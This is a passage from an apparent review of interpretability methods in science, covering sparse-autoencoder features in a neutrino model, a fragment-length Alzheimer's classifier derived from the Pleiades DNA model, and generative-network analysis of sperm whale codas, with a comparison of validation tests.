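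Beattie and colleagues used ADE20K's training labels to choose which layer and SAE to report, and Simon and Zou chose their SAEs by how well they matched Swiss-Prot. The results may be somewhat optimistic because the labels were not completely hidden during these choices.

### Three checks on a neutrino model

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing their SAE without reference to any physical concept. They studied PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and its final part, the direction head, uses them to predict where the neutrino came from. The SAE had 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active at a time.

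They fixed rules for three checks in advance and used separate events for discovery, confirmation and intervention. The first two checks use a score that gives the chance that a feature is more active on a random event with a property than on a random event without it, so 0.5 is guessing. This is how the clearest feature, which responds to bright events with little noise, performed:

| Check | What the researchers required | Result | Needs a label? |
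|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A score of at least 0.75, then a check on new events | 0.91 | Yes |
| Selectivity | The feature still separates events matched on brightness, direction and other properties | 0.79 | Yes |
| Causal relevance for direction | Removing the feature adds at least 0.05° to the error, more than removing similar features does, and mainly in events with the property | 0.03° (failed) | Only for the last part |
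| Causal relevance for uncertainty | Removing the feature changes the predicted error by more than removing similar features does | Predicted error rose by about a third (passed) | Only to say which way it should change |

Testing for selectivity removed many candidates. One feature scored 0.63 for clean events but only 0.55 after matching, so it probably tracked some other property. Only a few of the 1,024 features passed the first two checks, and most matched none of the concepts the researchers tested.

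The effect of removing the bright-event feature depended on which of the model's outputs was measured. Removing it barely changed the direction head's predictions, even though replacing the whole summary with its average moved them by 56°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the feature clearly changed this head's output with all four SAEs they trained. A claim that the model uses a feature should therefore specify which output depends on it.

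Another feature showed the opposite pattern. Its average activity rose with brightness, but it barely differed between bright and dim events, and the feature failed the selectivity check. Yet removing it added 15° to the direction error for bright, clean events, and increasing it above its natural value also made predictions worse. The researchers think it supports the summary as a whole rather than representing brightness. An intervention can badly disrupt a network by pushing it outside its normal range, so a large effect isn't enough to show that a feature represents something in particular.

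The most interesting result for unnamed features came from a different method, in which the researchers calculated how much the predicted neutrino direction would change if they nudged the 256-number summary in each possible way. One axis accounted for 98 per cent of the total sensitivity. They found nearly the same axis, 5.6° away, using separate events, and moving the summary along it changed the predictions. Yet its cosine similarity with every validated feature was at most 0.15, and it matched none of the simple physical quantities they tried.

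The researchers showed that this axis is stable across samples and affects the output, though they had no name for it. They still don't know what it tracks in the world, if anything, and it may not be a single mechanism. It captured none of the local sensitivity for a typical event and only 15 per cent on average, so a minority of very sensitive events produced most of the total.

### The case for using SAEs on unknown concepts

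Studies like these bear on a dispute about what SAEs are good for. Several large evaluations found that simpler methods do better. In one, Kantamneni and co-authors compared classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built on the original activations. Across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, the SAE classifiers did not beat the others. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

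Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these evaluations tested the wrong use of SAEs. In them, the researcher names a concept first, then uses the SAE to detect it or to steer a model with it. SAEs do worse at this because their reconstructions lose some of the information in the activations. They should be more useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't named, such as the qualities of a headline that predict how many people click on it. A researcher can't train a detector for a quality that nobody has suggested yet, but can look for one in the list of features an SAE supplies.

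The neutrino study supports the first part of this argument. A simple classifier trained on the full summary could distinguish accurate from inaccurate predictions with a score of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the checks for that task. Beattie and colleagues' comparison supports the second part, since SAEs found more withheld objects than the alternatives did. But SAEs are not the only way to look for unknowns. In the neutrino model, principal components also found the axis from dim, noisy events to bright, clean ones, and the sensitivity calculation revealed the unnamed axis behind the direction predictions.

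Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" narrowly, to mean that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand which concept would answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar, as it would be if surprise turned out to predict clicks. They define a concept by its description in ordinary language, so a feature that nobody can describe would not count as a discovery. Their argument gives good reason to use SAEs to find familiar concepts in unexpected places, but it applies much less to concepts that people lack.

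### Laboratory tests

One research group has drawn a hypothesis about DNA fragment length from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease. For the protein, genome and neutrino models, no experiment seems to have confirmed that a feature represents something previously unknown.

Some reports could be mistaken for experimental confirmation of a feature. The Evo 2 researchers confirmed some of the model's output in the laboratory, but they were testing DNA sequences it had generated, not the meaning of a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that changing certain features during protein design increased enzyme activity, but that activity was predicted by a computer. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of proteins as possible unknown enzymes, not yet tested by experiment. They selected these groups by searching existing domain annotations for words associated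 with enzymes, so even a successful experiment would not confirm an SAE feature.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers a more promising candidate. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some withstand heat much better than others. Features associated with high melting temperatures were active on parts known to stabilise nanobodies, but also on amino acids whose role nobody had studied. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and test whether the melting temperature falls more than it does after similar replacements elsewhere in the same nanobodies.

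## DNA fragment length in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Pleiades, a model built by the neuroscience company Prima Mente, analyzes these pieces to detect Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported that Pleiades relied mainly on the length of the pieces. Goodfire and Prima Mente then built a simple classifier from this finding and tested it on a new group of people, which few studies of other biological models have done.

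### Nine features that track length

Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents a DNA letter or a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. Methylation patterns differ between cell types, so they can help identify which tissue a fragment came from.

Prima Mente trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades's activations, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex. The classifier used DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. It summarized the fragments from each region, then combined those summaries into one for each person.

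Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. Probes can't show whether the classifier uses this information, so Goodfire also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's contribution from how much the classifier's output would change if the feature's activity changed slightly. Nine SAE features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

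This is good evidence that the classifier depends on something close to length. Deleting the nine features and measuring the loss of accuracy would have tested this more directly. Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* says the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no figures.

Length is also hard to separate from methylation. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. A feature that correlates with length could therefore be partly tracking methylation.

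A model like Pleiades can easily represent fragment length, because a longer fragment is a longer input. An SAE trained on a version of Pleiades with random weights might therefore find length features too, but Goodfire doesn't report this control. The control would not change the attribution result, but it would help show whether Pleiades had learned anything about length.

The shape of Pleiades's activations suggests that the model had picked up the common lengths of DNA fragments. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (DNA letters) wrap around the core of each spool and another 20 or so sit beside it, which is why the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long. When Goodfire plotted the activations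 in three dimensions, the different lengths formed a U-shaped curve that bent differently near some of these values. Goodfire describes the bending inconsistently, reporting a minimum near 167 in the results but peaks at 147 and 167 in the discussion. Pleiades learned to predict cell-free DNA, so it could have picked up the common lengths even if they had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

### From 2,478 measures to 11

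Fragment length is a familiar quantity, so the researchers could measure it without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measures. If nobody had been able to describe the feature, the researchers would not have known what to calculate from the raw fragments, but they could still have given the feature's activity to a simple classifier.

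They then replaced each person's values with ranks, to reduce the effect of differences between batches of samples. Suppose the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs. If a laboratory's method adds 5 to all of them, the ranks don't change. But if it adds 12 to the first region only, that region goes from shortest to longest. Ranking removes distortions that affect every region equally, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

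To choose among the candidates, the researchers resampled the 81 people 100 times. Each resample drew people at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. The researchers kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the 100 resamples. The final classifier was a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

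Here p is the estimated probability that the person has Alzheimer's, the x's are the 11 measures, and the b's are weights learned from the training data.

Resampling helps remove measures that depend on a few unusual people. It is much less effective at removing chance differences across the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Even if none of the 2,478 measures were connected with Alzheimer's, we would expect about 12 to have a p-value below 0.005. *The dangers of data double dipping* warns that blood tests for Alzheimer's can look more accurate than they are when researchers build and evaluate them on the same data.

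The important result therefore comes from 25 people in a separate cohort called OPTIMA. They differed from the training group mainly in age and method of diagnosis, and perhaps in how their samples were collected and sequenced.

### The result on 25 new people

Goodfire measured accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which the neutrino researchers also used for their features. Here it is the share of patient–control pairs in which the classifier scores the patient higher, so guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5 and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

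For comparison, the researchers applied the same selection procedure to two better-known kinds of measure, methylation and cell type. The cell-type measure is an estimate of how much of the DNA came from each kind of cell.

| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
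| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The length classifier probably did better than guessing, since its whole interval is above 0.5. Goodfire calls its performance strong on the training data and moderate on the new cohort. Some decline is normal for measures chosen because they worked well in one sample, as happened with the stock-return predictors.

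The evidence that length works better than methylation is weaker. Both could have a true AUROC of 0.70, for example, which is well inside both intervals. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two classifiers are equally good, so it is better to look at the difference between them, which is 0.23. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

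√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.55. The errors may not be independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people. A comparison that took this into account could be more precise, but Goodfire doesn't report one.

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. If the cohort had 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 patient-healthy pairs, and each patient would belong to 13 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.08. That is more than the apparent gain from 0.78 to 0.84 when methylation was added to length.

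*BioByte 146*, an issue of the Decoding Bio newsletter, gives an AUROC of 0.82 for the full Pleiades classifier. If the two figures are comparable, 11 simple measures account for most of Pleiades's ability to detect Alzheimer's from blood. But two classifiers can have similar scores and be wrong about different people, so the researchers would need to compare the two models' predictions person by person to find out whether the simple classifier reproduces what Pleiades does.

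### Disease or sample handling

None of this shows why patients' fragments differ in length. Goodfire lists this as a limitation, noting that length may predict Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with a confounder. A confounder here would be anything that changes fragment lengths and also differs between patients and controls.

Suppose a clinic processes patients' blood six hours after drawing it, but healthy volunteers' blood within one hour. If the delay changes fragment lengths, a classifier could separate the groups very well even if Alzheimer's had no effect on DNA. Like the scanner feature at the start of the report, the length features would be real in the model but reflect the delay and not the disease.

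Handling can affect these measurements. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* (Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues, 2018) examined 219 clinical samples. Short fragments typically made up 91.1 per cent of the DNA in samples processed promptly but only 82.5 per cent in archived ones, probably because blood cells had burst and released long DNA. Seven extraction kits also gave different fragment sizes from the same pool of plasma. However, blood from 23 healthy volunteers showed no significant difference between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and preservative tubes processed after one or three days, so good handling can prevent much of the problem.

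Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the share of short DNA fragments rose half an hour after people ate and had fallen again two hours after the meal. If patients tended to give blood after breakfast and volunteers came in fasting, a classifier could detect the resulting difference in fragment length.

The OPTIMA result makes some of these explanations less likely. A fault confined to the samples of the first 81 people would not help to classify 25 people from another cohort. Sample handling could explain both results only if it differed between patients and controls in a similar way in both groups. That could happen if both studies saw patients at clinics and recruited healthy volunteers separately.

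Other illnesses are another possible explanation. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) found differences in fragment length between 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (2026) examined fragment patterns in 1,576 people and, according to Inside Precision Medicine, linked changes in those patterns to liver disease, heart disease and diabetes. Matching patients and controls on age and sex doesn't ensure that both groups have the same rates of these conditions.

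To see whether the signal was specific to Alzheimer's, Goodfire tried its final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, so the classifier did no better than guessing. This suggests that it doesn't respond to neurodegeneration in general. The result is weaker evidence against a handling artefact, because a classifier that detected only differences in handling would also score about 0.5 if the Parkinson's study treated patients' and controls' blood in the same way. The classifier might also have failed because it doesn't work on that study's samples. Goodfire could have checked this if the study had included some Alzheimer's patients.

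### How new the finding was

Using fragment length to detect Alzheimer's is the mildest kind of novelty, because the quantity was already familiar. Unlike the unexplained features in protein models, it had a name, a unit and a large scientific literature, and researchers had studied it for years as a way to detect cancer. Goodfire had expected methylation to be the main signal and was surprised by length only because, by its account, earlier work had not linked length to Alzheimer's.

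Even the new use had been reported before. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at lengths of around 166 and 500 base pairs. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, with no significant difference. Both results can be right, because the median can stay the same while the mix of lengths changes. Goodfire's classifier also uses lengths within particular regions, which an overall median doesn't show.

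A page on Goodfire's *Life Sciences* work calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is too strong for a test on 25 people, especially since earlier work had suggested the same thing. The evidence better supports the research post's more modest claim that interpretability can help decide which of many possible signals to test first. The signal chosen this way generalized to new people.

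A larger study, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, gives the general idea some independent support. It analysed blood from 1,446 people and reports that fragment patterns could detect Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645 of them. But these patterns included much more than length, so the study doesn't test Goodfire's 11 measures. It also found that fragment sizes change with age, which makes the careful matching of the 81 people more important.

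No larger test of Goodfire's own classifier seems to have appeared by December 2026. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way and that a publication will follow. Prima Mente is also running Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to the trade publication GEN. If each site handles all its blood samples the same way, comparing people with and without Alzheimer's within each site would show whether handling explains the difference in fragment length.

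## Structure in sperm whale calls whose meaning is unknown

Nobody knows what sperm whales' calls mean, so researchers who study them have no record to check a classifier against, as the Alzheimer's researchers had with each person's diagnosis. Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, each less than two seconds long. They appear to learn codas from one another, and they make them only in company. Some coda types signal which clan a whale belongs to. Biologists classify codas by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. A 1+1+3 coda, for example, has two spaced-out clicks followed by three in quick succession, and a 5R coda has five evenly spaced clicks.

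In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) studied a neural network that had learned to produce codas, looking for clues about which properties of the sound might carry information. They did not try to translate the codas.

### Training a network to imitate codas

The training data were 2,209 recordings from tags attached to whales off Dominica between 2014 and 2018. They covered only the five most common coda types, each with four or five clicks.

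Three networks learned together. A generator turned 100 numbers into a sound. Five of the numbers were bits, set at random to 0 or 1, and the other 95 were random values between −1 and 1. A discriminator tried to tell the generated sounds from real codas. A decoder received only the generated sound and tried to recover the five bits. In symbols, the generator G and the decoder Q minimise, and the discriminator D maximises,

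V(D, G) − λL(G, Q)

Here V measures how well D separates real sounds from generated ones, L is a lower bound on how much information the sound carries about the bits, and λ sets the weight of L. The generator therefore had to produce coda-like sounds from which the bits could be recovered.

Beguš and colleagues argue that because five bits allow only 32 combinations, the generator will use them for the properties most important to a convincing coda. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the generator can also control the sound through the other 95 numbers. Training favours bits that are easy to recover, which may just be the ones that produce the most conspicuous differences.

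### Setting a bit far outside its usual range

To find out what each bit did, the researchers treated the generator as an experiment:

1. Choose a property that a computer can measure, such as the number of clicks.
2. Draw 2,500 sets of the 95 random numbers. Each set is a unit, like a patient in a drug trial.
3. Set one bit to −1 and the other four to 0, generate a sound for every unit, and measure the property.
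4. Raise the bit to 12.5 in 22 equal steps, using the same 2,500 units each time.
5. At each value t, calculate the average effect compared with a baseline value t′:

effect(t) = (1/N) Σ Y_i(t) − (1/N) Σ Y_i(t′)

6. Do the same for the other bits and compare the results.

Y_i(t) is the measurement for unit i when the bit equals t, and N is 2,500. Since every unit receives every value, differences between the averages can't come from the random numbers.

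The researchers treat −1 to 1 as the training range, within which each bit affects several properties at once. They expect that far above this range, each bit's main effect will dominate and its side effects will level off. The amplification test in chess also strengthened a feature to see what changed, but here the researchers set the bit to more than 12 times its highest training value.

The published table gives the average change in the number of clicks for each increase of 1 in a bit. Multiplying by the width of the range, 13.5 for the whole range and 11.5 for the part above 1, gives the approximate total change:

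| Bit | Change per unit, whole range | Change per unit, above 1 | Total, −1 to 12.5 | Total, 1 to 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 1 | +0.096 | +0.079 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

When the bits are set to values above 1, only bit 1 adds clicks. Bits 0, 2 and 4 each remove about one click. Bit 1's effect is no larger than theirs, but it is the only one of the four that does not level off. The researchers conclude that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks.

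Between −1 and 1, every bit raised the count by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of a click, and bit 1 did not stand out, as subtracting the last column from the one before it shows. The conclusion therefore depends on values that the generator never received in training, so the discriminator never checked the resulting sounds for realism. The sounds also became noisier as the values rose, and the researchers stopped at 12.5 to keep their measurements consistent.

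In a second network, trained separately with six bits, one bit again stood out for its effect on the number of clicks, although another had a smaller effect. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of one training run. The check covered only the click count, which biologists already thought important, and not the two new properties.

### The four proposed properties

| Property | How the researchers measured it | Bit | Effect of raising that bit | Effect of the other bits |
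|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | Count | 1 | +0.079 per unit above 1 | −0.087 to −0.038 |
| Regularity of timing | Standard deviation of the gaps between clicks | 1 | Gaps became more even at every click count from 2 to 11 | Similar for bit 3, mixed or opposite for the rest |
| Spectral mean | Average frequency of the clicks | 0 | +129 Hz per unit above 1 | −15 to +11 Hz |
| Acoustic regularity | Standard deviation of the clicks' average frequencies | 3 | +21 Hz per unit above 1 (less regular) | −31 to −10 Hz |

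The clearest result is for the spectral mean, or average frequency. Bit 0 raised it by nearly 1,500 Hz in total and the other bits barely changed it, though bit 0's effect appeared only at a value of about 5. The evidence for acoustic regularity is weaker. Bit 2's effect was larger than bit 3's and went in the opposite direction, and the researchers suspect that the effects of three bits had not levelled off.

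Bits 2 and 4 matched none of the four properties, so the method leaves them without an interpretation. If the decoder could recover them, they must have changed the sound somehow, but the method can test only properties that a researcher has thought of and can measure.

### Two grounds for trust

Beguš and colleagues first point to human speech, where networks of the same design had learned to link particular codes to words and particular bits to parts of words. As with Thurstone's boxes, this shows that the method can work when the answer is known, but not what it does with sounds that carry no message. Training rewards the generator for encoding something in the bits whatever the data, so a network trained on creaking doors might also have bits with consistent effects. The whales' tags also recorded echolocation clicks, used to find prey, which would make a useful control.

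Their second reason is that the network picked out click count and timing, which biologists already considered important. But biologists and the network may both have picked these because they are the most obvious differences between codas. The researchers also chose the training codas by type, which biologists define by click count and timing. Finding these two properties again is therefore weak evidence that the two acoustic properties matter to whales.

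Longer codas provide a better argument. Real codas with more clicks tend to have shorter, more regular gaps between clicks. The generated codas did too, although no coda in the training data had more than five clicks.

Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because shrinking all the gaps by the same factor also shrinks their standard deviation. For example, gaps of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Halving them keeps the rhythm the same but lowers the average gap by 0.15 seconds and the standard deviation by 0.05 seconds, a third as much. In the generated five-click codas, the standard deviation fell by about two thirds as much as the average gap, so the rhythm probably did become more even.

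The click detector could have exaggerated this, since it was biased toward evenly spaced clicks when a noisy sound could be interpreted in several ways. But it had the same bias when the researchers raised bit 0, which mostly made the timing less regular.

A property that the network clearly encodes may not matter to whales. The generator could use anything that varies between recordings, including the whale's depth or the position of its tag. According to the 2023 abstract, the method suggests that sperm whales encode information using the four properties. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) kept the title for the journal version, but say only that the model treats the properties as important and that their experiment happens "inside the model's world". They also accept that another training run could rotate or reorder the bits, so no single bit has a unique meaning.

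### Vowel-like patterns in recorded codas

The acoustic results prompted a closer look at real codas. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (November 2025), Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues cut out the silence between clicks and found that some codas had one strong frequency peak below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz, while others had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. They called the first kind a-codas and the second i-codas, because similar peaks, called formants, distinguish human vowels. In a smaller number of codas, which they called diphthongs, the peaks rose or fell from click to click.

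They think an air sac in the whale's head shapes the sound, as the throat and mouth shape a human voice. If the sac acts like a tube closed at both ends, its lowest resonant frequency is

f = c / 2L

where c is the speed of sound in air, 343 metres per second, and L is the length of the tube. A length of 2.2 cm gives about 7,800 Hz and 2.7 cm gives about 6,400 Hz. A change of half a centimetre could therefore produce one of the diphthongs they recorded, though they say such predictions are hard to test in sperm whales.

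Of 1,375 codas from tagged whales, 78 per cent contained only one type of click. If about 65 per cent of clicks were of the a type and each click varied independently, only about 12 per cent of five-click codas would contain a single type, so random variation between clicks can't explain the result. But anything that stays the same for a second or two, such as the whale's depth or level of excitement, would also make the clicks in a coda match.

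The network contributed less to the discovery of the vowels than Beguš and colleagues suggest when they say that an AI interpretability technique predicted them and acoustic analysis later confirmed them. It drew attention to average frequency, which the researchers had chosen to measure, and people then discovered the two types. Both studies used tag recordings made off Dominica between 2014 and 2018, so the second was not a test on new data.

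### Artefact, depth or excitement

A sperm whale's click contains several pulses because the sound reflects inside the whale's head. Zimmer (2005) showed that the pattern of pulses in echolocation clicks varies considerably with the recording angle. Overlapping pulses reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, leaving ripples in the recorded spectrum. The marine biologist Luke Rendell thinks these ripples could look like the vowels and the researchers did too little to rule them out, according to Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*.

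Two pulses separated by a delay d produce peaks 1/d apart. The two peaks of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart, which would require a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds. The second main pulse arrives about 3.1 milliseconds after the first, so it would produce peaks only about 320 Hz apart. In the click-by-click analysis, the researchers also cut off the audio 1.5 milliseconds after the click's peak. The main pulses are therefore unlikely to cause the i-coda's two peaks, but a reflection with a shorter delay could still produce them.

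An online reanalysis, *how articulate are the whales*, proposes that a reflection off the air sac produces the two types of call. Its author expected the types to disappear under different settings for detecting peaks, but in more than half of the settings, at least 90 per cent of the peak counts stayed the same. The author accepted that the pattern was real but argued that whales can't control it, because no known muscles could reshape a sound within 5 milliseconds. Commenters replied that a whale could adjust its anatomy before making the sound. This reply seems right, and both sides could be partly correct, because a whale that changed the shape of its air sac could also change the reflection.

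Whale movement is another possible cause. The tag sits on the calling whale, so its distance from the source hardly changes. Peak frequency had almost no correlation with heading or roll, but its correlation with depth was 0.59, which corresponds to about 35 per cent of the variance. Beguš and colleagues expected some effect, because pressure shrinks the air sac as a whale dives. They show that each pattern occurs at various depths, and that one diving whale made a falling diphthong and then a rising one, so depth alone doesn't determine the pattern. Comparing many a- and i-codas at matched depths would show how much depth contributes.

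To check whether the tag's position affected the recordings, the researchers compared 17 codas recorded by tags on two whales at once. The recordings matched almost completely, but all came from one session with one pair of whales. Beguš told Science News that the pattern also appeared in other laboratories' recordings, which the team had not yet published.

The same group's follow-up, *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* (2026), makes a pure recording artefact less likely. It reports that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas and that the vowels are related to coda type. There is no obvious reason for a tag's position to vary with coda type. According to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*, about half of the 1+1+3 codas were a-codas, while a-codas were more common in other types.

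Excitement could still explain these patterns, and the marine biologist Stephanie King considers it the more likely explanation. An excited whale might click faster and also tense the tissues around its air sac, which would change duration and vowel together. Shane Gero, who co-authored the whale studies, agrees that the vowels might reflect emotional state. If they do, they are real in the world, but comparing them with human vowels is misleading.

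The follow-up also found that when a click at the edge of a coda didn't match the rest, it often matched the neighbouring coda. The researchers compare this to how neighbouring sounds blend in human speech. A gradual change in the whale's depth or excitement could produce the same pattern.

### Whether whales respond to the difference

Rendell also objects that there is no evidence that whales respond to the vowels. The 2025 study includes a transcript of two exchanges between a tagged whale named Pinchy and another whale. In 17 cases, they called within a second of each other and both vowels were clear. The vowels matched in 10 of these cases, compared with about 8 expected if each whale ignored the other's vowel. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

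There is better evidence that whales respond to the timing of each other's codas. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, compared recorded exchanges with versions that had altered timing. Consecutive codas overlapped in 25.4 per cent of cases, against about 16 per cent in the altered versions. But whales took turns less often than chance would predict. A different whale began within two seconds of the previous coda's end in only 13.6 per cent of cases, against 23.4 per cent when Cordivari shuffled each whale's own intervals. Both results rely on the assumption that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average. The results suggest that whales coordinate their codas, but not by alternating turns as in a conversation.

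*Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the gaps between clicks in their codas and favoured one click pattern when ships were near. This is evidence that timing and coda type matter, but it isn't evidence either way about the vowels.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that plays a- and i-codas to whales, although researchers had played codas to sperm whales off Chile by 2005. A direct test would play pairs of codas with the same timing but different vowels and compare the whales' reactions.

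The same design could test an unnamed property. Researchers could generate pairs of codas that differ only in bit 2 and play both to whales. The sounds would have to be much more realistic than those the generator makes at extreme values. If the whales reacted differently to the two versions, they would have noticed something that bit 2 changes, even if no researcher could say what it was.

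## Which tests rule out which errors, and which work on features without names

A playback experiment could show whether whales notice an unnamed property of a coda, because the researcher only has to measure a reaction. Most of the tests that researchers apply to factors and features can do without a name too, but they catch different mistakes:

| Test | Error it rules out | Error it leaves | Needs a human concept? |
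|---|---|---|---|
| Noise baseline | Structure that chance alone would produce | Measurement artefacts, and structure already present in the input | No |
| Recurrence | An accident of one sample, seed or method | Any bias that every repetition shares | No |
| Known-case validation | A method that fails even when the answer is known | Failure on data unlike the known cases | Yes, for the known cases |
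| Out-of-sample prediction | A relationship that came from luck or from searching | Confounders and lasting measurement errors | No, but it needs an outcome to predict |
| Intervention | A feature that the model doesn't use | General disruption, and features that track nothing in the world | No, but it needs an output to measure |
| Teachability | A set of examples with nothing learnable in common | General improvement, or guessing what kind of answer is wanted | No |
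| Plausible explanation | Very little by itself | Noise, chance and wrong labels | Yes |

A noise baseline rules out only the kind of noise the researcher chooses. Parallel analysis removed 7 of the 16 factors in Horn's ability tests, but it would keep a factor caused by differences in item difficulty or by a habit of agreeing with everything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative account of the computation as well as against chance.

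Repeating a procedure repeats its biases. Varimax reached the same wrong solution to Thurstone's boxes from all 100 starting points, and a translated questionnaire may contain the same groups of near-synonyms in every country. Requiring a feature to recur can also rule out good features. The Boltz-1 feature for a histidine in kinases was biologically precise, but it had no close match in SAEs trained from other seeds.

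Success on known cases is evidence that a method works, but only on similar data. For example, the weighting scheme that solved Thurstone's box problem failed on a simpler one.

In finance, prediction on new data was the test that best separated real patterns from luck. Mined accounting ratios kept about half their returns, while portfolios based on ticker symbols kept none. The test is less informative about causes, because a feature can predict well for the wrong reason. The fragment-length classifier worked on 25 new people, but differences in how blood samples were handled could explain its success.

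Tests that intervene on a feature and tests that teach it to a student both need a comparison. In a neutrino model, deleting a feature that had failed the selectivity check still added 15° to the error on bright, clean events. Students taught a concept from AlphaZero learned its prototypes, but they also improved on random positions.

Explanations are the weakest evidence because people and language models can explain almost anything, including untrained networks and stock predictors whose returns later fell by half. An explanation becomes useful when it implies something we can check. Researchers checked 16 descriptions of the contexts in which protein features were active, and 5 failed.

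A lasting measurement artefact can pass most of these tests. Wrongly recorded bond prices produce a pattern that exceeds noise, recurs and predicts new records, and a model trained on those records would probably use it. The best way to expose such an artefact is to change the measurement, as researchers did when they compared personality answers from interviews and websites. The researcher doesn't need a name for the factor, but does have to suspect what might be distorting the measurement.

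### Criteria from the older fields

Researchers who study a neural network can delete a feature and run the same input again. Psychologists cannot set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value, and economists cannot rerun a decade of trading without one group of investors, so they rely on substitutes, such as checking whether an outside variable relates to each test in proportion to that test's loading on general intelligence. A network also stays the same after someone publishes a finding about it, so a failed replication is easier to interpret than the decay of a stock predictor, which may weaken because investors trade on the published result.

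Checking whether a feature recurs with a new SAE seed tests only the extraction, because the model and its activations haven't changed. This differs from checking whether a factor recurs in a new sample of people, which tests whether the factor belongs to the population. To imitate a new population, researchers would have to retrain the model itself, which is expensive for large models.

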